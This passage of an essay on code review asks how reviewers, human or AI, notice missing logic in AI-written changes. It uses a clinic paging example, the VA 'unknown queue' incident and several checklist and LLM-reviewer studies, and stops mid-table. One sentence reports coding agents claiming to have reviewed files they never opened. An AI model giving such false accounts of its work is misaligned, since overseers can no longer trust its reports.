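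In the fourth step, the team works out why the unsafe cases could happen and why a correct action might have no effect. The nurse may have left her pager on a desk, its battery may be flat, or she may be busy with another emergency. The clinic can't prevent all of these, but a timer that waits for her acknowledgement covers them all, as well as causes nobody has thought of.

The table applies the third step to the clinic and turns each unsafe case into a question a reviewer can ask about a diff. The last column gives the answers for the assistant's five lines.

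| Action and guide word | What could go wrong | Question for the reviewer | In the five-line change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label: not given | The classifier is down | If the classifier fails, which line still brings the message to a person? | No such line |
| Label: wrongly given | An urgent message gets the label "routine" | Who reads the routine queue, and how soon? | Not visible in the diff |
| Label: too late | The classifier hangs | How long does the code wait for a label, and what does it do then? | No limit in the diff |
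| Page to nurse: not given | The paging service refuses the page | Who finds out that the page never went out? | No one, as far as the diff shows |
| Page to nurse: wrongly given | The page goes to a nurse whose shift has ended | Where does the code look up who is on call now? | Not visible in the diff |
| Page to nurse: too early | The nurse opens the queue before the message is there | Does the message enter the queue before the page goes out? | Yes |
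| Page to nurse: stops too soon | The pager rings once while she is out of the room | Does anything repeat the page until she acknowledges it? | Not visible in the diff |
| Second page: not given | The nurse doesn't acknowledge the page, and nobody else hears of the message | If nobody acknowledges, whom does the code page next, and after how many minutes? | No second page |
| Second page: wrongly given | The doctor gets a page after the nurse has responded | Does an acknowledgement cancel the second page? | No second page |
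| Second page: too late | The server restarts during the wait and loses the timer | Does the wait survive a restart? | No wait |

The reviewer can now say exactly what she is looking for. The questions about a failed classifier and an unacknowledged page expose the two rules that the assistant left out. To answer three other questions, she has to consult the paging service, the staff rota or the person who reads the routine queue, and she may find that the clinic already handles those cases.

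Some of the questions also expose weaknesses in the ten-line program. If the paging service is down, the page to the doctor will fail too, and if the doctor doesn't answer, the program pages nobody else. The clinic may choose to accept these risks, but it hasn't made that choice until somebody raises them.

A sceptic could object that the table has a row for the second page only because its author already knew about the doctor. In version B, a team might leave that action out of its first drawing. It would still have the constraint that somebody else must hear about an unread message, and in the fourth step it would consider the case of a page that the nurse never sees. But the team would learn from these only that it needs a rule, and people at the clinic would have to specify the doctor and the ten minutes.

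### The "unknown queue" at Veterans Affairs

The Mann-Grandstaff medical center in Spokane, Washington, discovered after the event what happens to orders when nobody is responsible for the failed ones. The hospital, which the US Department of Veterans Affairs runs, switched to a new electronic health record from Cerner (later Oracle Cerner) on October 24, 2020. The primary account is VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (July 2022), a report by the department's Office of Inspector General, its internal watchdog. AI did not write this software, and Cerner's customers were already discussing the unknown queue on a user forum in 2014.

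To order an appointment or a scan, a doctor or other provider had to choose a location from a drop-down list. The list included locations that the system could not match to that kind of order. If the provider chose one of them, the system showed the order as successful but sent it to a holding list called the unknown queue. It did not alert the provider, and staff at the clinic that should have received the order never saw it.

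Four days after the switch, patients' questions about scans that nobody had scheduled prompted a radiology technician to report missing orders. Cerner's service desk found more than 2,000 lost orders the next day. By June 2021, the system had failed to deliver more than 11,000, of which 8,531 were for radiology and 2,512 for other services.

In 1,286 assessments, clinical reviewers identified 149 adverse events, which they classed as 2 major, 52 moderate and 95 minor. In one of the major cases, a psychiatrist ordered a follow-up visit in four weeks for a homeless veteran with depression who had recently screened positive for suicide risk. The order went to the unknown queue and nobody booked the visit. Six weeks after the first appointment, the veteran called a crisis line with a plan to harm himself, and a hospital admitted him. In a minor case, a patient with uncontrolled diabetes waited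 14 months for an appointment.

The department's Deputy Secretary, Donald Remy, disputed much of this account. He described the queue as a deliberate failsafe that staff were meant to check, and blamed its backlog on a process failure shared by the department and Cerner. He cited minutes from January 2020 as evidence that the two had discussed the queue before the switch. He also argued that the radiology orders didn't belong in the count, which would leave 2,512. VA OIG replied that staff had to deal with all the radiology orders, and found no evidence that Cerner had given the department usable information about the queue in advance.

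Both sides agreed that the queue worked as its designers intended. In this it resembles the clinic's error handler, whose log is useful only if someone knows to read it. According to Remy, hospital leaders in the region later opposed removing the queue because they found it useful once they knew how to use it.

The older record system alerted the provider to an invalid order and blocked the provider from signing it. The replacement lost this protection. Version A of the clinic change also loses a protection that the earlier system had, but through a pull request rather than a switch to a commercial product.

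Applying "not given" to the delivery of an order would have raised the right question: who finds out if the order doesn't reach the clinic? Applying "wrongly given" to the confirmation message would have raised the same question, because the provider received a confirmation for an order that was never delivered.

Picking the right guide word is easy when we already know what went wrong. A team analysing the whole health record in 2020 would have faced thousands of combinations, and nothing marked this one as special. The designers had evidently thought about undeliverable orders, since they built a queue for them. A team might have written "goes to the unknown queue" beside "not given" and moved on. To prevent the harm, somebody would have had to ask who reads that queue, and we can't know whether anyone would have.

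Repair was slow even after the problem was known. Cerner removed the unmatched locations in September 2021 and added an alert in February 2022. On the morning of June 23, 2022, the inspectors found 522 orders in the queue across six medical centers. Later that day, an official told them that the work was complete and that the queue held 28 orders on average.

### Do these methods find omissions?

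Leveson and Thomas claim that many evaluations have compared STPA with HAZOP, fault trees and other older methods, and that in every one STPA found all the accident scenarios the older methods found and many more, often involving software. In some cases, they say, analysts did not know that the system they were studying had already had an accident, and only those using STPA found the cause. They also report that STPA took much less time and money.

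If these results hold, they are good evidence, especially the trials in which the analysts didn't know about the accident. But Leveson invented the method, and the handbook gives no counts, descriptions of the analysts or details of how anyone judged the scenarios. For some of the comparisons, it refers readers to presentations at the method's workshops at MIT. A longer list of scenarios may also contain more that don't matter, which would take up a reviewer's time as over-rejection does. The claims justify trying STPA on a paging system, but a team can't tell from them how many missing escalation paths STPA would find.

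A shorter tool from the same tradition fits the clinic closely. Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues, in *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems*, ask 16 questions about a system's requirements, which Lutz put into plain English. The authors wrote them mainly for safety-critical control systems but consider them suitable for all types of system, and chose areas that typically get too little attention. Several apply directly to the clinic:

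- Do the requirements say what the software does if an expected input never arrives, including how long it waits and when it starts counting? The nurse's acknowledgement and the classifier's label are both expected inputs.
- Can the software check whether its output had the intended effect? At the clinic, the effect is that a person has read the message.
- Does every path out of a hazardous state lead to a low-risk one? In the ten-line program, the path ends with a page to the doctor, who may not answer either.
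- Can timers or other values left over from a shutdown affect the next start? The ten-minute wait may begin again, or disappear.

For missing inputs, Jaffe and colleagues also ask for the point after which a late arrival can no longer change the result. Suppose the nurse acknowledges the page just as the software is calling the doctor. If nobody has decided whether the doctor's page should still go out, the decision falls to whoever writes the code, which may now be an AI assistant.

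The checklist records what experienced engineers had learned to look for, but it takes experiments to show whether reviewers who receive such questions find more omissions.

A NASA technical bulletin also recommends robust off-nominal testing, which means running software under abnormal conditions, to uncover logic that is missing because nobody anticipated a situation. For the clinic, this would mean switching off the classifier or leaving a test page unanswered and seeing who hears about the message. Somebody still has to choose the abnormal conditions, and guide words are one way to do so.

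### Cost, expertise and gaps in the analysis

Nobody will hold a hazard workshop for every five-line change. Thomas (2024) writes in *STPA Scenarios New Approach* that newcomers need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. Suppose a developer, a nurse and a doctor spend four hours on the clinic's message routing, which is 12 hours of staff time. That is far too much for one change that takes a minute to read, but if 40 pull requests touch message routing over the next two years, it averages 18 minutes for each (720 minutes ÷ 40).

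The analysis makes sense only for a workflow in which a silent failure can hurt someone, not for the page that displays the clinic's opening hours. Skipping it can also take a lot of time. According to VA OIG, the first round alone of clinical review at Mann-Grandstaff took over 400 hours.

The analysis also depends on people who know the work. A developer can combine "not given" with "page the nurse" without help, but she can't tell whether ten minutes is safe or whether the supervising doctor is free to answer at night. Lutz recommended informal communication between teams for this reason, and thought hazards should clearly be tracked across team boundaries. If a nurse spends an hour working on the table, reviewers may not have to guess about such details for years afterward.

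A language model could draft the table quickly, since pairing each action with each guide word takes no knowledge of the clinic. It might well suggest a second page, because paging systems commonly have one. But an unwritten rule won't be in any documents the team could give the model, so someone at the clinic would have to supply or correct the details. A polished draft also makes the missed-alert error more likely, because the staff who check it may take a missing row to mean that nothing can go wrong there.

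No method can guarantee that the list is complete. Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe control action "provably complete", but this covers only the ways a listed action can be unsafe, not whether the team has listed every action, loss or circumstance. Practitioners have trouble with the later steps too. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to write scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly so reviewers can check for gaps.

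Some rules become known only when the software is in use. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, argue that teams working on complex systems such as spacecraft keep discovering requirements during and after deployment. The clinic might learn in its first winter that nurses acknowledge pages to silence them and read the messages later. The timer would then stop before anyone had read the message, and no row in the table covers that case.

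A table can also narrow a reviewer's thinking, as the pruned fault tree did for the mechanics studied by Fischhoff and colleagues. If its ten questions seem to cover everything that could go wrong, she may not think of an eleventh. Adding a row for "anything else" would probably help only a little, since a similar branch in the fault tree did little to help the mechanics.

### One analysis for each workflow

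Most of these burdens shrink if the team analyses a workflow once and reuses the questions for every pull request that touches it. Safety engineers already reuse their work this way. NASA's *SWE-134* sets requirements for all the agency's safety-critical and mission-critical software. For example, the software must start in a known safe state and must reject out-of-sequence commands if running them in that order could cause a hazard. No project has to rediscover these rules, and a reviewer can look for each one by name.

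A list can also serve a group of similar products. *Safety Analysis of Requirements for a Product Family*, by Lutz, Helmer and colleagues, extends an existing safety checklist and applies it to representative members of a family of flight displays for commercial aircraft. A clinic that pages staff about messages, laboratory results and prescription errors could start with one set of questions for all three, then add questions specific to each.

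The team should keep the answers as well as the questions. The question "If nobody acknowledges, whom does the code page next?" is useful to a reviewer, but the answer, "the supervising doctor, after ten minutes", gives her something to compare with the diff. Once the rule is written down, a developer can write a test for it, and the assistant can receive it with the original request. This suits the many developers in Newman and colleagues' survey who wanted more to happen before review. Leveson and Thomas also recommend linking every unsafe action to its hazard and every hazard to its loss. A reviewer who wonders whether the ten-minute wait still matters can then see that it protects patients from an unread message, and won't let an assistant delete it as clutter.

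Reused questions go out of date when the workflow changes. If the clinic starts to accept text messages, or an outside call centre replaces the supervising doctor at night, a reviewer using the old table may approve code that is wrong for the new arrangement. The team can catch many of these cases by having someone who knows the clinic's work fill in new rows whenever a pull request adds an action or a recipient that the table doesn't cover, before the reviewer approves it. Changes in how people work are harder to catch, because a clinic can move its doctors to a different rota without anyone opening a pull request.

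## Whether a prompt or a checklist makes reviewers find the missing path

A team that has analysed its message routing for hazards has a list of questions to ask about every change. Whether those questions help depends on why reviewers miss the omission. If they are focused on something else, a one-sentence reminder to think about unanswered messages should be enough. If they don't know that the doctor must hear about an unanswered page, only a question that includes the rule will help. If they are short of time, a checklist could do harm, because answering it takes minutes they would otherwise spend reading the code.

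In the holiday-system experiment, a general warning helped few of the reviewers who had not noticed the missing check. But they had already read the code once, and nobody gave them a checklist.

### A security reminder, with and without a checklist

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested reminders and checklists together. They asked 150 people to review the same 160-line Java change, which let users register for a website. Most participants were working engineers, and 65% reviewed code daily. The researchers had planted two flaws. When a database query failed, the program wrote the whole query to its log, including the user's email address and unencrypted password. It also hashed stored passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can now defeat.

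Braz and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group only reviewed the code. A second also learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. The other two groups got the same information and a checklist, either a general one with 22 questions or a tailored one with seven, all relevant to the change.

The questions came from a 78-item list by OWASP, a foundation that publishes web security guidance. Both checklists covered the two planted flaws. Participants answered each question with "yes", "no" or "irrelevant", and the review page warned anyone who tried to finish with questions unanswered.

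| Condition | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints 61% in the last cell, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

Braz and colleagues report that the instruction made developers eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability. Like the sevenfold figure in the holiday experiment, this is a ratio of odds, which were 84 finders to 33 non-finders in the three instructed groups and 8 to 25 in the other group. Instructed reviewers were three times as likely to find a vulnerability (72% compared with 24%). The eightfold figure also includes people who had checklists, but the table shows that the instruction did about as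 well by itself.

Neither checklist produced a significant further gain, but the groups were too small to show that checklists don't work. The standard errors in the paper's statistical model imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 4 for the tailored checklist's effect on the odds of finding the weak algorithm, so the checklist could have more than halved those odds or quadrupled them. The three instructed groups detected the password in the log at the same rate, which gives no sign of a benefit from either checklist.

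Reviewers who were given no instruction and missed the password in the log mostly said they had been concentrating on something other than security (nine mentions) or had overlooked the code (six). Only four mentions concerned a lack of knowledge. Inattention seems to have been the main problem, and one instruction raised detection from 3% to 46%.

Lack of knowledge was the most common reason reviewers gave for missing the weak algorithm (ten mentions), and some of them had a checklist. One of those with a checklist hadn't known how vulnerable MD5 was and wrote, "I estimated during the review that it was a good choice." If asked whether the algorithm was strong enough, this reviewer would have sincerely but mistakenly answered "yes". Asking whether the code used MD5 would have worked, because the question would have identified the problem.

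The only uninstructed reviewer who found the password in the log worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about logging card numbers, so this reviewer had received both the knowledge and the reminder long before the experiment.

There is less evidence about review time. People who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the password in the log, and people with longer interruptions were less likely to. Neither relationship was significant for finding the weak algorithm. Careful reviewers may also be slower, so this doesn't show that more time would have helped the others.

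### Why the result may not hold for omissions

Both planted flaws were visible in the code. One line sent the query to the log, and another named MD5. Once reviewers started thinking about security, these lines looked suspicious, so a checklist had little to add. The finding that checklists added nothing may not apply to the clinic change, which has no suspicious line.

The instruction's success may not carry over either. Suppose the clinic tells its reviewer to concentrate on patient safety. In version A, she will probably look harder at the removed lines and see the old rule about the doctor. In version B, she will reread "page the on-call nurse" and may well find it reassuring. A general prompt may therefore help less with omissions, leaving more room for a specific question to help than there was in the security experiment.

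A prompt could at least mention absence, like the instruction that helped people with Rassin's puzzles. A reviewer's prompt might be "this change may need something that isn't in the diff". Adding it takes almost no effort and might start her looking, but it wouldn't specify what to look for.

The experiment also can't show whether instructed reviewers became more accurate or only more suspicious. Everyone reviewed the same flawed change, so the experiment didn't measure how often they would wrongly object to a sound one. A clinic that adds "look for missing escalation" to every review could catch more omissions but also get pointless objections to changes that need no escalation, such as a new button colour.

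### Checklists compared with step-by-step scenarios

Older research suggests that the form of the help matters. *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) compared three ways of reading a specification, using 48 graduate students. Porter and Votta then repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at the telecommunications company Lucent Technologies, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*. Of the checklist research described here, their work is the closest precedent for hazard-based review, because some reviewers followed a procedure designed to expose missing behaviour.

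The reviewers worked in teams of three. They read specifications for a car's cruise control and for a system that monitors water levels in a steam generator, with two hours for each. Porter and Votta knew of 26 faults in one document and 42 in the other, none of them planted. Each team used one of three methods on each document:

- With ad hoc reading, reviewers had a list of fault types and no further help.
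- With the checklist, all three reviewers also had the same questions, which the researchers took from industrial checklists. One was "Are undesired events considered and their required responses specified?"
- With scenarios, each reviewer had a different procedure for one class of fault, such as missing or ambiguous functionality.

Under the procedure for missing functionality, the reviewer was to list the events that the system monitors for each requirement, then work out whether any sequence of them would produce no output. For the clinic change, the list might be: a message arrives, the classifier returns a label, the classifier fails, the page goes out, the nurse acknowledges it, ten minutes pass. A reviewer who tries "the page goes out, ten minutes pass" will find that the program does nothing more. She could discover this without knowing about the supervising doctor. But she has to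 think of listing "ten minutes pass" as an event, and nothing in the assistant's five lines suggests it.

Professional teams found 38% of the faults with scenarios, 26% with ad hoc reading and 16% with the checklist. Students found 51% with scenarios, compared with 35% for the other two methods together. The checklist was no better than ad hoc reading for the students and significantly worse for the professionals.

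The comparison is useful because Porter and Votta built the scenarios from the checklist, replacing its questions with instructions for answering them. The scenarios covered only about half of the faults the checklist did, yet the people who used them found more faults. This suggests that reviewers need instructions for answering a question at least as much as the question itself.

However, the gain could have come from how the scenario teams divided the work. Each of their reviewers looked for one class of fault, while everyone on a checklist team looked for everything. Teams that started with scenarios also kept them for the second document, so Porter and Votta couldn't rule out that these teams were more able. Each figure for the professionals comes from only four inspections. The detection rates also combine omissions with other faults in specifications, so we can't tell from them how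 many missing escalation paths reviewers would find in code.

### Checklists and inexperienced reviewers

A checklist should help most when reviewers have no method of their own. According to Braz and colleagues, *The Effect of Checklist in Code Review for Inexperienced Students* (Rong, Li and colleagues, 2012) presents evidence that checklists can guide students through a review. Braz and colleagues also cite a study by Oladele and Adedayo in which undergraduates with a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms.

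*An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist-based and Ad Hoc Code Reading Techniques* (Akinola and Osofisan, 2009) found no significant difference between students who reviewed code with a checklist and those who reviewed it without one. Twenty final-year students at the University of Ibadan looked for 18 errors planted in a 156-line Java program that did matrix arithmetic. The ten with a checklist found about 35% of the errors, and the ten without one found about 43% (p = 0.267).

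That conclusion understates the difference. For the statistical test, Akinola and Osofisan grouped the students into imaginary teams of one to four people and compared the teams' averages, which left only four numbers for each condition. Their individual scores show that students found an average of 8.2 of the 18 errors without the checklist and 6.0 with it. A standard t-test on those twenty scores gives a p-value of about 0.005, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The checklist students also spent less time, an average of 42 minutes compared with 59. Perhaps some of them stopped when they reached the end of the list. With ten students in each group and one small program, this is weak evidence about working developers, but it doesn't suggest that any checklist is better than none.

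A more elaborate checklist isn't necessarily better either. In *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) had developers review three changes with no aid, a checklist, or a guided checklist that included instructions on how to proceed. They found no strong relation between guidance and performance, although the checklist seemed able to reduce mental effort. Wurzel Gonçalves told Horizons, a Swiss research magazine, that the guided version didn't make reviewers more efficient on complex changes because it restricted their approach. A simple checklist worked better for those changes. The participants had little reviewing experience, so experts may respond differently.

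These results conflict less with the success of scenarios than they seem to. Guided checklists and scenarios both prescribe steps, but each scenario reviewer had one narrow task and was reviewing a specification rather than a program. Prescribed steps may help reviewers find one kind of gap but hinder them when the steps cover a whole review.

*Evaluating the Effects of Automated Test Results, Model Solutions, and Checklists* adds two other aids to the comparison and examines how accurately student reviewers judge whether code works. A model solution could help reviewers find omissions because it contains the missing lines, as do the removed lines in version A. But a clinic with a new message service would have to write one.

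The Braz, Porter and Akinola experiments used material written by people, so they don't show whether a checklist helps reviewers catch more problems in an AI assistant's changes. Newman and colleagues' survey recorded only opinions about remedies. Over-trust in the assistant is one reason to expect a checklist to help with such changes. Unlike the "Verify" prompt in Skitka's flight simulator, a checklist question about unanswered pages would appear whether or not the assistant had mentioned them.

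### Three ways to ask about the unanswered page

Suppose the clinic decides to put one question to everyone who reviews a change to its message routing. It might choose any of these:

- Is error handling adequate?
- Is there an escalation path?
- Which line runs if nobody acknowledges the page within ten minutes, and which test shows it?

The error-handling question leaves the reviewer to work out which failures to check. If the code has a try-catch block that writes to a log, she can answer "yes" in good faith without considering what happens when nobody answers a page. Porter and Votta's checklist question about undesired events has the same weakness, since it helps only someone who can already name the events.

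Asking whether there is an escalation path is much better, because it names the behaviour, so the reviewer no longer has to think of it herself. That should be enough if inattention was the only problem, but she can still answer too quickly. She might count the program's urgent messages to a nurse as escalation, or vaguely remember that the paging service repeats unanswered pages. One reviewer in the security experiment missed the weak algorithm by making a similar assumption: "I was expecting that this could be configured in another part of the software."

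To answer "Which line calls the doctor if the nurse hasn't acknowledged the page within ten minutes?", a reviewer has to find the line rather than tick "yes". She reads past "page the on-call nurse" and sees that the program ends there. If the paging service calls the doctor, she has to open that service's code to find the line. If no such line exists, she can tell the author that it's missing. The question also contains the rule, so a reviewer who has never worked in a clinic learns that pages must be acknowledged within ten minutes.

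Asking for a test makes the question even harder to answer carelessly. None of the clinic's three passing tests covers a nurse who doesn't answer a page. A reviewer who only looked for a line of code would accept a timer that the code never starts, but a test of an unanswered page would fail.

This ranking is based on reasoning, because none of the experiments described above compared wordings like these. The scenarios offer some indirect support, since replacing a general question with a specific search was associated with better detection. *Code Review Comprehension*, a study of how reviewers work, found that they compare the code with the solution they expected and with an ideal one. That is also consistent with the ranking, because the ten-minute question gives reviewers part of the solution they should expect. The security experiment is a reason for doubt, because even a checklist tailored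 to the change didn't produce a significant gain. But people could answer every question on that checklist with "yes", "no" or "irrelevant", so the experiment didn't test questions that require a line number.

A hurried reviewer can cheat on the ten-minute question too, and might just write down the number of the line that pages the nurse. But a colleague can look up that line and see that the answer is wrong, which a mistaken "yes" wouldn't allow. The assistant could also fill in the answer before the review starts. The reviewer then wouldn't have to search for the line, but she would still have to open it, because the agents that Smyth and colleagues tested often claimed to have reviewed files they hadn't opened.

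If the clinic knows its rule well enough to write "ten minutes" on a checklist, it can and should write an automated test for the rule and spare the reviewer. The checklist question is still useful in version B, where the message service is new and nobody has written the test yet, and in version A if the assistant rewrites the tests along with the program. Once a reliable test covers the rule, the team can remove the question to keep the list short.

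The larger limitation is that someone has to know the rule before they can ask about it. A team that hasn't analysed its hazards or consulted the clinic's staff can ask only the weaker questions.

### Long lists, routine ticking and hazards nobody listed

The clinic's hazard table has ten questions. Suppose the reviewer has to answer all of them for each of the forty changes she receives in a busy week, with 12 minutes for each change. At half a minute per question, the list takes five minutes and leaves her seven for the code. To read a 100-line change in that time, she must read about 860 lines an hour, more than twice the fastest rate that the older inspection guideline recommends. Any question that requires her to open another file would probably take longer than half a minute.

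The list takes little time if the team uses it selectively. If only two of the forty changes touch message routing, the ten questions take ten minutes a week. The team would need a reliable way to recognise those changes, such as automatically attaching the questions to any pull request that edits certain files. Those files would need to include the paging service, since a change there could affect urgent messages without touching the routing code.

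Akinola and Osofisan repeat the common advice to keep a checklist to one page, or about 25 items. The general checklist in the security experiment was within that limit, and cutting it to seven questions didn't significantly improve detection. A short list takes less effort to use, but shortening a list evidently doesn't alone make people find more.

The order of the questions may matter too. *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) describes an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 developers spent less time on the last file of a change than on the first, and were much less likely to find a defect in the last file. Nobody in that experiment used a checklist, but if attention declines down a list as it does across files, the question about the unanswered page should come before the one about duplicate pages.

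Repeated use of a checklist may be a bigger problem than its length. Suppose one routing change in fifty lacks an escalation path it needs. A reviewer who answers "yes" to "Is there an escalation path?" without looking will be right 49 times out of 50. She saves time on every review and gets no feedback that would make her stop. Even in the security experiment, where people saw the checklist only once and were warned about unanswered questions, a few admitted that they ignored it or read it after finishing the review. A team can reduce this temptation by asking for the escalation path's line number, since the right answer changes with the code.

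A completed checklist can also give false confidence. Akinola and Osofisan point out that checklists usually come from past defects, so reviewers who follow one may miss classes of defect that nobody has recorded. If the clinic has had trouble with unanswered pages but never with a classifier that hangs, its list may cover only the pages. The reviewer answers every question correctly and approves the change, and the completed list seems to show that she checked for silent failures.

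Reviewers could partly guard against this by writing their own question before they open the diff. For *Assessing the Students' Understanding and their Mistakes in Code Review Checklists*, Chong, Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn (2021) collected 1,791 checklist questions from 394 students. Braz and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the students could anticipate defects and write reasonably good checklists. The clinic's reviewer could read only the pull request's title, then spend a minute or two writing down one way an urgent message might reach nobody.

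## Whether AI reviewers and generated tests can find what is missing

An AI reviewer could read the clinic's whole paging service in seconds, without the backlog or fatigue that can make human reviewers rush. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that human review of most changes should end. That would help the clinic only if an AI reviewer or an AI-written test could detect a missing page to the doctor.

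### The case for ending human review

Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues that having agents write code while people review it is a dead end. An agent can write hundreds of lines of plausible code with subtle errors, which a person then approves because it looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny would take too long. He also argues that human review can't scale because people don't read any faster as agents produce more code, so review becomes a formality. He would have an independent agent review each change and bring in a person only when that agent is uncertain or the change crosses a set risk threshold.

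The growing queues and silent approvals at He and colleagues' company fit this account. But Monperrus presents no new data, and his evidence that agents review better than people is thin. Monperrus cites their success at fixing real GitHub issues in the SWE-bench benchmark, but those issues have already been described, so the benchmark doesn't test whether agents notice problems nobody has mentioned. His claim that people miss deep bugs relies on the Microsoft paper by Czerwonka and colleagues, whose comment counts can't show how many defects reviewers missed. In Newman and colleagues' survey, developers who used AI for review did not find it easier to keep up.

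*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian et al., 2026) identifies the same bottleneck but proposes that people supervise specialised agents and keep the key decisions. It cites a study in which AI help increased the number of minor issues reviewers found, but not the number of serious defects.

Review practice also varies. Adams and colleagues built their system at Meta to approve low-risk changes automatically. Kamalı and colleagues cite research by Gousios and colleagues, done before coding agents existed, in which 75% of GitHub projects required peer review of every contribution. Monperrus himself accepts that some regulated code needs a named person who is legally accountable for it.

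He would also keep people for high-risk changes and those that depend on requirements no agent has seen. The clinic change fits both descriptions, but somebody has to recognise that, and the change looks routine because it is short and passes its tests. An agent that has never seen the ten-minute rule may not report any uncertainty, because it has no indication that a rule is missing.

As with the checklist questions, the clinic could decide in advance which files trigger a human review, but the reviewer would still have to find the omission.

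Monperrus suggests guarding against missed defects by running several independent agents and requiring all of them to approve. If each of three agents has a 60% chance of missing the clinic's omission, and their misses are independent, all three will miss it about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). If they miss it for the same reason, such as not having been given the rule, the chance that all three miss it could stay at 60%.

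### AbsenceBench

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models notice what is missing in a very simple setting. They deleted about a tenth of the lines from a document, gave a model both the original and the shortened version, and asked it to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and diffs from GitHub pull requests. Each diff had 10 to 200 changed lines, and they deleted only from those lines.

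Fu and colleagues scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of missing lines that the model found with the share of its answers that were correct. If ten lines are missing and a model lists ten, four of them correctly, it scores 40%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning had the best score of the 14 models on pull requests, also 40%, compared with its 96.0% on number sequences and 72.7% on poems. Finding added lines was much easier, and the three models tested on insertions scored at least 86.2% on pull requests.

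Fu and colleagues propose that models miss deletions because of the attention mechanism in transformers, the design behind these models. A transformer processes text by relating each piece to other pieces, and a deleted line leaves nothing to relate to. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Without extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on pull requests rose from 35.7% to 64.9%. The result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also shows how many lines are missing and where, which would help any reader.

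These scores are dated because they come from models available by mid-2025. The task also differs importantly from code review. Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program could solve it by comparing the two documents. A diff does this for version A of the clinic change, marking the deleted rules with minus signs much as the "missing line" marker did, but version B has no original to compare with. Fu and colleagues warn that even a model that solved their benchmark might not notice subtler omissions, such as a missing step in an argument.

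### Missing facts in medical notes and answer keys

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham et al., 2026) tested a subtler kind of absence, a fact missing from a medical note. Some doctors use AI to draft a note from a consultation, and a second model, the judge, can check the note against the transcript. Fox and colleagues removed a known fact from some notes and added or altered one in others, then measured how often the judge scored the flawed note below the intact one. Guessing would give 0.50. Across eight judge designs, the results were 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 for missing ones.

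Rewording the instructions and taking several votes did not make the judges usable on single notes. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one worked better, but both versions of this method still missed most of the notes with omissions. One detected 36.9% of them and raised false alarms on 6.2% of complete notes. The other detected 24.6%, with false alarms on 2.7%.

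People may not have the same weakness in this setting. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as objective errors. Physicians know what a medical note should contain, so the result may apply only to code reviewers who have built paging systems.

Checking fact by fact works because the transcript contains the fact that the note leaves out. In version A, a model could use the removed lines in the same way, listing each old rule and looking for it in the new code. In version B, the model would have only the request for the change, which doesn't mention the doctor.

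A similar gap appears outside medicine. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted errors in answer keys and asked models to review the keys. The models detected wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. An answer key is an easier case than the clinic change, though, because the question determines which answers belong in it.

### AI review of patches from coding agents

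In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied omissions in code written by agents. They collected 154 attempts by a GPT-5.4 agent to fix issues in ten open-source Python projects. Each attempt produced a trace (a record of the agent's steps) and a patch (the change it proposed). Hidden tests showed that 101 attempts were defective. Of these, 76 were omissions, 16 contained no change and 9 broke something that had worked.

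Guo and colleagues count a missing branch, implementation or check as an omission, and some omissions leave a visible clue. In one example, the web framework Django was supposed to reject any value other than True or False for a certain search option. The agent added a check that the value was in (True, False), but Python treats 1 as equal to True, so 1 still got through. A reviewer who knew this could spot the problem in the agent's line. The clinic change contains no similar clue about the doctor.

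Reviewers that saw only the issue and the patch missed most omissions. Guo and colleagues set aside 32 of the attempts to design their method, including nine omissions. Llama 3.1, a small 8-billion-parameter model, accepted all nine. GPT-4.1 had a catch rate of only 27%. Both models rejected few good patches because they accepted nearly everything. Giving reviewers the agent's full trace didn't solve the problem. With the trace, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 caught only 17% of omissions.

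AI reviewers caught far more defects when their notes named the missing code. Guo and colleagues made 15 defective patches by deleting one branch from a correct solution so that the code still ran. GPT-4.1 caught 53% of these with organised notes about the change and 100% when the notes also named the deleted branch. The small Llama model went from 7% to 100%. An empty section in the same format didn't produce this gain, so the improvement came from the information itself.

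This strongly supports asking a reviewer about the unanswered page rather than whether error handling is adequate. But Guo and colleagues knew what was missing because they had deleted it. For a real patch, the notes could only suggest what might be missing, and nobody had checked those suggestions. The notes led to more defective patches being caught, but also more good ones being rejected. On the 32 design attempts, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the defective patches and rejected 86% of the good ones.

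The table covers the other 122 attempts, 90 defective and 32 good. The last two columns show the results when reviewers also learned how each attempt did on the official hidden tests.

| Reviewer (billions of parameters) | Catch rate with unchecked notes | Over-rejection with unchecked notes | Catch rate with official test results | Over-rejection with official test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
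| Llama 3.1 (8) | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5 (32) | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
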